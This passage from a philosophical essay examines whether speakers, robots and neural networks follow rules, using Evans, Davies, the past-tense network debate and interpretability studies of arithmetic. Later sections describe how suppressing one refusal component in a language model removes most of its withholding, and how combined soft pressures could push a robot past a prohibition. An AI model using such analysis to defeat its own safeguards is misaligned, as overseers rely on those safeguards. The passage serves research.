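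The two speakers learn and lose the language differently. Suppose each has met only the nineteen sentences that contain "John" or "is bald", which together include every word in the language. The speaker with twenty states should understand the other 81 sentences when she first hears them, while the speaker with 100 states still has to learn them. If an injury destroys the state for "John", the speaker with twenty states loses ten sentences at once, whereas the speaker with 100 states loses only one sentence with each state. Evans expected neurophysiology to finally settle which kind of speaker someone was. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because evidence about learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological theory we accepted.

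Patterns of loss can mislead, however, as Martin Davies showed with an imaginary case that Thornton describes. A speaker has memorized all 100 meanings separately, but her memory stores them in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, one that reaches them row by row and another that reaches them column by column. If the supply to John's row fails, she loses the meanings of all ten sentences about him, just as the speaker with twenty states would, even though the supply has nothing to do with what the cells contain.

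Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that "John" is really the name of another man. If she has one state for the name, changing that state changes her understanding of all ten sentences, but if she has the grid, she has to correct ten entries.

Revision can also distinguish the theory with twenty-one axioms from a third theory with twenty, in which the axiom for each predicate includes its own instructions for combining with a name. If names and predicates came to combine differently in the language, the theory with twenty-one axioms would need one revision and the theory with twenty would need ten.

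Thornton suspects that someone could adapt the nutrient case to revision too, so that entries changed together for reasons unrelated to their content. He concludes that what Evans and Davies describe isn't knowledge of any kind, because it isn't connected to the speaker's own reasons or concepts.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, shows how little their account requires. She imagines someone who carries around a spare heart and predicts other people's heartbeats by unknowingly experimenting on it. When this person is asked about a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, an answer of 120 beats per minute comes to mind. Each feature of the spare heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, affects a whole group of the person's predictions, just as an axiom would. Heal argues that, on Davies's account, this person has a tacit theory of the heart simply because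 she has a heart to experiment on.

That may be a good reason not to call the structure knowledge. But Davies's account still identifies which responses will change or fail together, which is what matters to someone who wants to know whether a trained habit will hold.

### Davies's conditions and Wright's objection

Davies later set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding explains with neural networks in mind. The first, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something, as a word or a command does. The second and most important, causal systematicity, requires that when several responses follow a common pattern of meaning, a single inner mechanism helps produce all of them. The third, syntactic structure, is unrelated to grammar here. It requires the inputs in the pattern to share a physical property that makes them all engage that mechanism.

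Wright objected to Evans that evidence about inner causes gives us no reason to prefer axioms about the meanings of words to a plain list of the 100 sentences. A theorist could account for the same patterns of learning and loss by keeping the list and adding hypotheses about the brain, such as that a single state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "John". Wright also noticed that Evans gave the speaker twenty states for twenty-one axioms. Someone with the twenty states already combines names and predicates correctly, so the axiom about combining them seems unnecessary. And because Evans defined the states for names by reference to the states for predicates, and the other way round, a reader can't understand either definition without already understanding the other.

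According to Thornton, Alexander Miller answered the first point by arguing that a theory is a theory of meaning if the standards it has to meet ensure that it yields meanings, whatever its axioms are literally about. The mismatch in numbers may also be less serious than it looks, since Evans's twenty states fit the theory with twenty axioms quite well. The robot's builders could concede Wright's main objection. A list of forbidden acts, together with the hypothesis that one mechanism blocks them all, gives the builders the same predictions as a general rule. But without that hypothesis, the list predicts nothing about acts that aren't on it.

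Wright himself suggested treating a theory of meaning as something like a computer program. To understand how pigeons find their way home, we could first write a program that would guide a device home from unfamiliar places, then ask how the bird's body carries out that program. He saw no reason why each item in the program should correspond to exactly one brain state. This allows for systems that spread information over many parts, but we would still need evidence that the pigeon runs this program and not another with the same results.

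### Ten acts and ten objects

Suppose the hospital widens its rule so that the robot must do nothing to the medicine cabinet. The robot can perform ten acts: open, close, push, pull, lift, tilt, wipe, unlock, unscrew and lean on. The ward contains ten objects, including the medicine cabinet, a linen cupboard and a sink. The rule forbids ten of the 100 combinations of act and object.

Three robots with different mechanisms all keep to this rule perfectly:

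- One has ten separate inhibitions, each the result of penalties for a single act. One inhibition stops it from opening the cabinet, another from pushing it, and so on.
- Another has one shared mechanism, which becomes active whenever the medicine cabinet is the target and then blocks the arm, whatever the act.
- The last stores the sentence "do nothing to the medicine cabinet", and its control program reads the sentence before every movement.

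The robot with the shared mechanism has tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense, and the robot with the sentence represents the rule explicitly. The robot with ten inhibitions only conforms to the general rule, although each inhibition guides it in following one narrow prohibition.

| Change | Ten inhibitions | Shared mechanism | Stored sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer disables one inhibition, the mechanism or the sentence | One forbidden act becomes possible | All ten become possible | All ten become possible |
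| The robot gains an eleventh act, drilling | Nothing stops it from drilling the cabinet | The mechanism blocks drilling if it controls the new tool | The program blocks drilling if it checks the sentence first and counts drilling as doing something to the cabinet |
| The medicines move to the linen cupboard | Ten inhibitions need retraining | One mechanism needs retraining | One phrase needs replacing |

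The shared mechanism is safer in one respect and riskier in another. Suppose each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The robot with ten inhibitions then has almost a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one, while the robot with the shared mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of losing all its protection. The expected number of acts that become possible is the same for both, 0.1 per year. If any one of the ten acts could spill the drugs, the robot with ten inhibitions is nearly ten times as likely to become dangerous. But when the shared mechanism fails, all ten acts become possible at once.

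The shared mechanism has a clearer advantage when the robot gains a new act. Once the robot has a drill, there are 110 combinations, and the rule forbids eleven of them. The robot with ten inhibitions has never received a penalty for drilling the cabinet, so it has no inhibition against doing so. The shared mechanism already covers drilling, because it responds to the target and blocks the arm that holds the drill. If the robot instead learned to ram things with its wheels, a mechanism that blocks only the arm would not stop it.

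Disabling a part can mislead an engineer, just as loss could in Davies's grid. Suppose ten separate inhibitions all depend on one fuse. If the fuse blows, all ten forbidden acts become possible, and the engineer may conclude she has found a shared mechanism. She would discover her mistake if she gave the robot a drill, because the fuse powers the existing inhibitions but doesn't create one for drilling.

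The first two changes in the table don't distinguish the shared mechanism from the stored sentence. An engineer can distinguish them by replacing "medicine cabinet" with "linen cupboard" in the robot's memory, which redirects all ten prohibitions at once without training. She could also damage the program that reads the sentence, which would disable any other stored rules too, such as one against entering the isolation room.

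These tests also don't show what the shared mechanism responds to. On the ward with only one white cabinet, a mechanism that follows the colour rule would give the same results in every test. Davies's conditions answer Quine's challenge because they identify further evidence that distinguishes a general rule from a list with the same results. But they don't distinguish between two general rules that agree on every case the robot has met. To distinguish those, the builders still need a grey medicine cabinet or a way to trace which features of the camera image activate the mechanism.

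### Distributed networks and edited facts

In 1990 Davies argued that many neural networks can't have tacit knowledge. His argument concerned networks with distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for a word and each unit takes part in many patterns. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had pointed out that the pattern for a word varies with its context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". The inputs about coffee therefore have no exact property in common, and the network fails the condition of syntactic structure. Different inputs about coffee may then engage different processes, so Davies concluded that the network also lacks causal systematicity.

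Budding replies that this condition is too strict for large language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. These models convert each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the word a position in a mathematical space. Words with similar meanings lie close together in this space. Budding argues that closeness can serve in place of an exact shared property, because it lets the model detect similar inputs and process them in the same way.

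Her condition is weaker because it requires inputs to be close to one another rather than to share an exact property, and closeness is a matter of degree. An oddly worded request to open the medicine cabinet might be too far from the usual requests to engage the mechanism that blocks them, and the condition doesn't specify where that boundary lies.

Whether similar inputs share a mechanism is an empirical question. Budding relies mainly on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. To find where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they disturbed the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece until the answer came back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to components in the model's middle layers. Meng's group proposed that these components work somewhat like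 a lookup table, taking in the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" and returning information about the tower, including its city.

The researchers then changed the model's connection strengths so that the pattern for the tower would bring up a different city, such as Rome. The edits usually carried over to questions with different wording and left answers about unrelated subjects mostly unchanged. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, a model wrote about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. This experiment is close to Davies's test of revision. If the model had memorized every sentence about the tower separately, editing one should not have changed the others.

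Some edits failed to carry over to similar questions, and some changed answers about other things. Budding suggests that some edits may have missed the common mechanism, or that such mechanisms have no sharp boundaries in a network whose units each take part in several processes.

Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty when they repeated the work in 2023. They found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researchers changed the structure that normally produces the answer, because they may have added a new influence that overrides it. The model may also store the same fact across several layers.

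Meng's group worked with an early language model, GPT-J, but Budding thinks it reasonable to expect similar structures in later ones. Her November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, sets out criteria for judging such interventions and applies them to two methods. She finds convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of the methods identifies tacit knowledge.

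The edits also concern facts, whereas a prohibition is an instruction. Even perfect results for the Eiffel Tower would show only how a model connects a thing with its properties, and a different mechanism might stop a model from acting. In a comparable experiment on the ward robot, the builders would retrain it to perform one forbidden act, pushing the medicine cabinet. They would then check whether it also began to open, lift and tilt the cabinet, and whether its behaviour in the ninety permitted combinations stayed the same.

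## Neural networks that behave as if they had rules

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to put English verbs into the past tense. It went through much the same stages as children do and could form the past tense of verbs it had not been trained on, although it contained no statement of any rule. Linguists and psychologists have argued since then about whether speakers need rules. More recently, researchers have begun to trace the mechanisms inside trained networks. This work can show whether a single mechanism produces all the behaviour that a rule describes.

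### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English usually get a few common past tenses, such as "came" and "went", right at first. Later they start to say "comed" and "goed", and over several years they return to the correct forms. In the middle stage they can also supply endings for invented words. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko found that children who accepted "rick" as the name of an action would say "ricked" for the past. They could not have memorized "ricked", because nobody had said it to them, so Berko concluded that they unconsciously knew the rule.

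In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that behaviour can closely follow a rule that no part of the mechanism contains. They compared this to a honeycomb, where a rule describes the regular cells but is not stated anywhere in the wax. On the account they cite, the cells form because balls of wax press against each other.

Their network represented each verb as a pattern of active and inactive units. To produce this pattern, the researchers split the verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came" became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. They then replaced each group with sixteen broader descriptions that many other words share, such as "a consonant that blocks the mouth, then a vowel, then a consonant that blocks the mouth". The network had 460 input units, one for each possible description, and 460 output units that described the past tense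 in the same way. Every input unit connected to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 connections.

To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the active input units. The further this total exceeds the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to switch on. All the strengths start at zero. During training, if a unit stays off when it should be on for the correct past tense, the program adds 1 to each of its connections from active inputs and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit switches on when it should be off, the program does the reverse.

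The first ten verbs were very common, eight irregular and two regular. After ten passes, the network did quite well on all ten. The researchers then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained the network for 190 more passes. Its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once. For about twenty passes it favoured forms like "comed" over "came", and then it slowly recovered.

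A toy network of eight input and eight output units shows why this happens. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. One of the eighteen patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays the same. After training on only the exception and one regular pattern, the network got each output unit right about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it on all eighteen, and after ten passes it was swapping 7 for 8 in the exception too, because the regular patterns had strengthened the connection from 7 to 8 far more often than the exception had weakened it. After 500 passes, the connections from units 1 and 4 had become strong enough for the network to get the exception right nearly every time.

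The full network's stages depended on a similar change in its training. Regular verbs made up a fifth of its first vocabulary and four fifths of its second. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that this exaggerated how suddenly a child's vocabulary changes.

They then tested the network on 86 verbs it had not trained on. It produced "wept" for "weep" and offered both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was among the answers strong enough to count. The network also chose correctly among the three sounds of the regular ending, as heard in "walked", "jogged" and "patted". It thus passed a version of Berko's test for having a rule.

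Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a theory of how children learn the past tense needs rules only as descriptions of the language. In this report's terms, they showed that a network can mostly conform to a rule without explicitly representing it. Their result leaves open whether the network had tacit knowledge of the rule. In the toy network, the strong connections between 7 and 8 work much like a single mechanism for swapping, although the network stores no explicit instruction to swap. The full network is harder to assess, and the best evidence comes from its errors.

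### Pinker and Prince's objections

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*, in which they counted the same 72 answers more strictly. The network gave the correct form alone for only 48 verbs. For twelve more, it gave the correct form and at least one competing form, such as "membled" beside "mailed" and "toureder" beside "toured". For six verbs it gave only wrong answers, such as "slept" for "slip", and for another six, including "jump" and "pump", it gave no answer strong enough to count.

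Rumelhart and McClelland had noted that children do not apply rules perfectly either. In Berko's study, young schoolchildren gave the regular past tense for only 51 per cent of the invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such tests underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who never say "membled" and who notice their own slips. The network had already been trained on each of its verbs at least 190 times.

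They traced the network's failure to give any output for "jump" to the way it stores what it learns. The rule for regular verbs is to add an ending to the stem, whatever the stem sounds like. It works even for stems with a sound that English lacks. Anyone who pronounces the composer's name in the German way knows that the past tense of "to Bach" would be "Bached", ending in a t sound. The network has nothing that stands for "any stem". It links particular sounds to particular endings, so a new verb gets the right ending only if it shares enough sounds with familiar ones.

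This objection bears on whether one mechanism lies behind the rule. According to Pinker and Prince, much of the network's tendency to add the regular ending comes from features that many verbs share, such as their final consonant, but some comes from features of particular words. The network is therefore somewhere between a speaker with a single state for the past tense and one with a separate state for every verb. We should expect such a network to have a mixed record on unfamiliar verbs, as this one does.

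Other objections concern what the network can and can't learn:

- "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only sounds must treat them alike. It also can't tell the "fly" of an insect that flew from the "fly" of a baseball player who "flied out".
- The network could learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave them unchanged. No human language forms words by reversal.
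- The three regular endings follow the same pattern of sounds as the plurals "cats", "dogs" and "horses". A separate network for each part of grammar would have to learn this pattern afresh each time.

Pinker and Prince also showed that a system of rules could make the childlike errors. They sketched a program that forms a narrow rule from each verb it receives and merges rules that make the same change. From "tipped", "walked" and "paced" it gets one rule, which adds a t sound after certain consonants, with a strength of 3. The rules then compete, and each rule's score is its strength times how well it matches the word. Suppose the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75, so it scores 0.75, while the regular rule has a match of only 0.2. At strength 2 the regular rule scores 0.4 and loses, but at strength 4 it scores 0.8 and the program produces "speaked". So we can't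 tell from a child's mistakes whether the child has rules or connections.

### The same verbs in modern networks

Some of these objections apply only to the 1986 design. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder, a type of network developed for translation. It takes in a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense one sound at a time, using its record of the input as it goes. Unlike the 1986 design, it preserves the order of the sounds and learns its own numerical description of each one. They found that it learned the correct generalizations and that its errors often resembled human ones.

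They deliberately set aside whether the network used rules. In their view, we may call any system rule-governed if it picks up systematic patterns. They also couldn't tell whether regular and irregular verbs took separate paths through the network, because its internal computations were opaque. Their result is about whether the network's behavior conforms to rules, so it doesn't settle whether rules guide that behavior.

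The match with people was also weaker than it first appeared. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network several times and compared its answers on invented verbs with people's. The fit varied between runs. Even when they treated each run as one participant and pooled the results, an older rule-based model fitted the human answers better.

German plurals are a harder test because no single ending covers most nouns. In English, the regular ending is also the most common, so a network that extends the most common pattern will seem to have the rule. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reports that encoder-decoder networks extended the most common German plural ending to invented nouns but, unlike German speakers, did not extend the rarer endings to unusual-sounding nouns. *How do we get there?* (2022) reports that transformers, the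 kind of network behind today's language models, did well on new regular English verbs, but their answers to invented verbs matched people's only weakly.

Researchers still disagree about whether people use rules to form the past tense. McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and that a verb's sound and meaning affect how people inflect it, as network models predict and a uniform rule does not. But a theory with graded, competing rules, like Pinker and Prince's, can also predict gradual learning. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, wrote that it was not clear who had won, though they thought the network's core ideas had spread through the study of language.

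By 2025 researchers were asking the same question about large language models. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had GPT-J turn invented adjectives into nouns, and compared its choices between "-ness" and "-ity" with the predictions of a rule-based model and a model that works by analogy with stored words. For adjectives that nearly always take the same ending, such as those in "-ish", the two models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For adjectives that vary, such as those in "-ous", the analogy model did better. Testing only the regular adjectives would have revealed little about how GPT-J chose the endings, since those choices also fit a rule.

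### Soft constraints and hard rules

In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky explained how a network without hard rules can behave almost as if it followed them. A hard rule determines the outcome whenever it applies, whereas a connection between two units is a soft constraint, which other connections can outweigh. A positive connection favours having the second unit active whenever the first is. The network settles into the state that best satisfies the constraints, weighted by their strength.

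Smolensky's example was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if one resistance goes up. The network has many small constraints, each favouring one combination of changes that Ohm's law allows, but no stored statement of the law itself. If the question has a definite answer and the network has unlimited time to settle, its answers obey the law exactly. If time is short or the question contradicts itself, it gives an answer that fits most of the constraints. Smolensky compared the hard rules to Newton's physics, which describes large objects very accurately although quantum mechanics describes what they are made of. His account of competence and performance differs from Chomsky's. On Chomsky's view, the speaker has the rule and memory limits interfere with it, whereas on Smolensky's, the rule describes what the network would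 do under ideal conditions, and the constraints that make it follow the rule also produce its lapses.

The ward robot could work this way. Suppose a red cross on a door counts 10 against reaching for it. A nurse's request counts 4 in favour, an urgent tone 3 and a visible packet of bandages 2. All three together bring the total to only –1, so the arm stays back. "Never open the medicine cabinet" then describes everything the robot does all year. But if a door left ajar also counts 2 in favour, the total becomes +1 and the robot reaches in. Tests that apply one pressure at a time would miss this, because none of the four comes near 10 alone.

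A soft constraint can be as strict in practice as a hard rule. If the cross counted 100 and everything else together could never exceed 20, no combination of other factors would move the arm towards a door with a cross on it. The robot would still be avoiding crosses, though, rather than medicines.

### Representations without rules

Smolensky's picture left open how a network gets from one representation to the next. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in *Representations without Rules* (1989) that a mind could have structured representations, such as beliefs about who did what to whom, without exact rules governing how one leads to the next. They accepted that each unit follows exact rules, but denied that anyone could write a program that refers only to the representations and predicts every step. They thought the only generalizations at that level have exceptions that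 nobody can list in advance.

One objection is that the units' rules make this impossible. The rules for the units and the network's present pattern of activity together fix its next pattern. An interpretation specifies what each pattern represents. So the present representation seems to fix the next one, which would be a rule about representations. Horgan and Tienson had already tried to answer this argument. In a 1994 reply, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa maintained that it could be made to work, and that their position was therefore inconsistent with the kind of network they hoped would support it.

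Many patterns of activity can represent the same thing. Suppose two slightly different patterns in the robot both represent "medicine cabinet ahead", but one leads to "stop" and the other to "reach". The units follow their rules exactly in both cases, but no rule about "medicine cabinet ahead" determines what comes next. A defender of Aizawa could split the representation in two, or say that it leads to "stop" in 95 per cent of cases. But splitting it every time two patterns lead to different results could produce a list as long as the list of patterns, much like the theory that gave the meanings of 100 sentences one by one. Even if Aizawa is right that some rule always exists, it may be too long for the robot's builders to use.

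Whether a trained network has such a short rule is something that we can only find out by examining it.

### A network that adds by turning wheels

The clearest case so far is a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers run in a loop like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, they go from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 = 13, since 126 is 13 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on examples of such sums, without a definition of addition, and worked out how the networks found the answers.

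The network gives each number a position on each of several wheels, which turn at different speeds. To add two numbers, it combines their angles on each wheel and picks the number whose positions fit the combined angles best. The figures below use two speeds chosen for illustration. Over 113 steps, the slow wheel turns once and the fast one turns 40 times.

| | Slow wheel | Fast wheel |
|---|---|---|
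| Turn for each step of 1 | 3.2° | 127.4° |
| Position of 55 | 175.2° | 168.8° |
| Position of 71 | 226.2° | 47.8° |
| The two combined, less any full turn | 41.4° | 216.6° |
| Position of 13 | 41.4° | 216.6° |
| Position of 14 | 44.6° | 344.1° |

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y – sin x · sin y

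For 55 and 71 on the slow wheel, this gives (–0.997)(–0.692) – (0.083)(–0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4°. To choose an answer, the network in effect turns each wheel back by every candidate number, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. A candidate's score is the sum of the cosines of the angles left on all the wheels. The number 13 leaves no angle on either wheel and scores 1 + 1 = 2. On the slow wheel alone, 14 would score 0.998, almost tying with 13. On the fast wheel, 14 is 127.4° off and scores –0.608, so its total is only 0.39.

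Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation, and confirmed that the network relied on these rotations. Quine's Danish schoolboys could not provide this kind of evidence. Each wheel contributes to every sum, so the network has a high degree of causal systematicity, although it has several copies of the mechanism where a textbook would have one.

The mechanism predicts that, once the wheels are in place, the network can add any two numbers from 0 to 112 whose positions it has learned, even if it has never met that pair. A network that had memorized the sums one by one would have no answer for a new pair. There are only 12,769 such sums, so researchers can test them all, which would be impossible with ordinary addition. The prediction doesn't extend to numbers such as 113 or –1, because the network has no position for them and no way to work one out.

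The network did memorize at first, getting all its training sums right and doing badly on the rest. Much later its accuracy on new sums rose sharply, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual. The wheels grew stronger while the network was still using memorized answers, and it then shed the memorized part. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a move from rote memorization to principled understanding. For a long stretch, no one could have told from the network's perfect score on its training sums which mechanism was producing it, and the robot's perfect year on the ward has the same weakness as evidence.

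Networks trained on the same sums don't always learn the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changes to the training settings led networks to add in qualitatively different ways, and proposes a more abstract procedure that they all share. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studied a simpler type of network, the random connection strengths a network starts with determine which wheel speeds it ends up using. Networks that give identical answers can differ inside, much as the schoolboys did, and whether we say they follow the same procedure depends on how abstractly we describe what they do.

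### Arithmetic by many narrow heuristics

Large language models can also add, but the evidence suggests they do it less tidily. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several models solve short arithmetic problems. They found that the models relied mostly on a fairly small set of neurons (individual units of the network), each applying a narrow heuristic, rather than on a general procedure or a memorized table of answers. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, or when the result ends in a certain digit, and then raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one neuron that they classified as responding to results between 4 and 6 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005".

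Suppose a model has to add 68 and 57. One neuron makes every answer from 110 to 130 more likely, another does the same for every answer from 120 to 140, and a third for every answer that ends in 5. The answer 115 gets a boost from two of them, but only 125 gets a boost from all three, so the model outputs 125. It gets the sum right even though no single neuron does the addition or is specific to this sum.

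This arrangement lies between a single mechanism and a list. Each heuristic helps with many sums, and each sum uses many heuristics, but no component contributes to every sum. A new sum will therefore probably come out right if many heuristics cover its range, but may come out wrong if few do, even if it looks no harder. Disabling one neuron should damage a scattered group of sums, whereas removing a wheel from the adding network weakens the evidence for every answer.

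Kripke's quus function matches addition for small numbers and then departs from it. It seems far-fetched that a person would calculate this way, but a collection of heuristics could. It might match addition where the training data were dense and depart from it elsewhere, with nothing in the model marking where the match ends. Tracing the model's computations could show its builders where to look for such departures, but it would not settle whether the model "meant" addition and made a mistake.

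Later work found that a model can use the same heuristic in more contexts than the phrase "narrow heuristics" might suggest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer. Another worked out the last digit, using a component that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. The same component was active in quite different texts, such as one where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. Because the component handles one small part of addition in many settings, the model may have less trouble with a sum in an unfamiliar setting than with a sum that has unfamiliar numbers.

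### One component behind many withheld answers

A language model's refusals resemble the robot's boundary more than the model's arithmetic does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, the model got 48.1 per cent right, about what it would score by guessing.

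They traced the change to the model's attention, which draws information from earlier parts of the text. Components that detect harm interacted with a component linked to refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal component alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

Suppressing this one component recovered about 58 of the roughly 67 correct answers the model had lost. The component looks much like the shared mechanism that blocks all ten acts on the medicine cabinet, and it has the same weakness, since a single change removed most of its effect. The other nine or so answers suggest that something else also contributed. All the questions had the same form and stated harmful intent openly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the component would respond to a user who hides that intent. As with the edits to the Eiffel Tower's location, suppressing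 a component may also override the normal process rather than cleanly remove its cause.

### How much of a network anyone can trace

All of these successes concern either a very small network or one narrow behaviour of a large one. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. Another was the growing need to find out why models had misbehaved in particular cases. A Google DeepMind team that includes Nanda had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic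 Vision for Interpretability*.

Networks are hard to explain completely, partly because many neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If networks combine unrelated functions in single neurons, researchers have to separate them before they can look for a mechanism that corresponds to a rule.

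Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers misread these famous cases and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of connections. In the last layer of one early image classifier, almost no neurons made sense. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, at least 99 per cent did. Cammarata presents this argument as a working hypothesis.

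If it holds up, tracing will become much easier, but understanding each neuron is only part of finding a rule. Nikankin and colleagues could describe many of their arithmetic neurons clearly in a few words each, but none of those descriptions was a rule for addition. To predict the model's answer to a new sum, they still had to work out how the neurons' effects combined.

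## Experts who act without consulting rules

Nobody gave those networks a rule for adding or for forming the past tense. People who learn to drive or play chess usually start with rules, yet years later they act well without thinking of any. They may still be applying the rules, only faster and unconsciously. Or practice may have replaced the rules with trained responses, in which case experts are good evidence of how much an agent can do with dispositions alone.

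### From novice to expert

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an applied mathematician and a philosopher at Berkeley, held that practice replaces the rules. In a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), they divided the learning of a skill into stages. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates them with a driver:

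| Stage | What the learner relies on | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognize | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Maxims about things she has learned to recognize from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | A plan she chooses, which determines what matters | Considers her speed and the road surface on an exit ramp, decides she is going too fast, then decides how to slow down |
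| Proficient | An immediate sense of what matters, then a decision | Feels that she is going too fast on a wet bend, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | An immediate sense of what matters and what to do | Lifts her foot off the accelerator without deciding to |

Novices perform badly because they follow rules that don't take context into account. For example, a driver whose rule makes them shift up too soon on a hill will stall. With experience, learners notice so much that they have to choose a plan that lets them ignore most of it. They have no rule for making that choice, and they feel responsible for the result. On Dreyfus's account, elation and remorse then strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and weaken the others, until learners see the situation the right way without deliberating. Experts have also seen how many different responses turn out, so they don't have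 to deliberate about how to respond either. By one estimate, an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

On this view, an expert has learned to tell a huge number of situations apart and has a response ready for each, rather than running through the novice's rules at high speed. Hubert Dreyfus (2002) concluded in *Intelligence without representation* that skills are stored as dispositions to respond to situations, and that skilful action requires no representations in the mind or the brain.

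### Rules that experts no longer use

The Dreyfus brothers aimed this account at expert systems, programs meant to match specialists by applying their rules. Their *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes how engineers questioned specialists and programmed the answers into a computer. One program, MYCIN, diagnosed blood diseases from test results. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, compared an expert's rules to the steps of tying a shoelace, which a child has to think about and an adult does not. But when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would say it was true only until you had seen enough patients. He complained that knowledge then threatened to become "ten thousand special cases".

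Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that an expert's knowledge consists of special cases. In their view, an expert who has to state rules falls back on the ones he learned at school, and is "forced to remember rules he no longer uses". They thought a program built from those rules might be competent but would never be an expert.

This argument applies to machines that depend on what experts can put into words. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied partly on records of experts' games instead. According to Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, it stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position from one of those games came up, the program checked which moves the grandmasters had made, how often, and how the games had ended, and it favoured moves with a good record. It could therefore use the experts'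 skill without anyone having to state a rule.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed neural networks, which also learn from examples. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they suggested that networks might show that intelligent behaviour needs no theory of the world. They also saw that when a network gives an unexpected answer, it may have failed to generalize or it may have been sorting inputs in a different way all along, which is the difficulty the grey medicine cabinet raises. They suspected that a network might need human desires, emotions and a humanlike body to generalize as people do. That suspicion now looks too strong, since *What Can Computers Do Now?* describes deep learning systems that handle image and text tasks at a human level.

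However, a network that learns from examples may still end up with a rule. The network that learned modular addition saw only examples, yet its builders found a compact mechanism inside it that adds. Hubert Dreyfus may be right that experts have no such mechanism, but we can't conclude this from how they learned.

### Chess at speed and under distraction

The brothers' best-known evidence comes from a test of Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Dreyfus reports that Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, even though the adding kept his analytical mind fully occupied. But Dreyfus gives no scores, and he tested only one player. Kaplan was also the stronger player, so he could have played below his usual level and still won.

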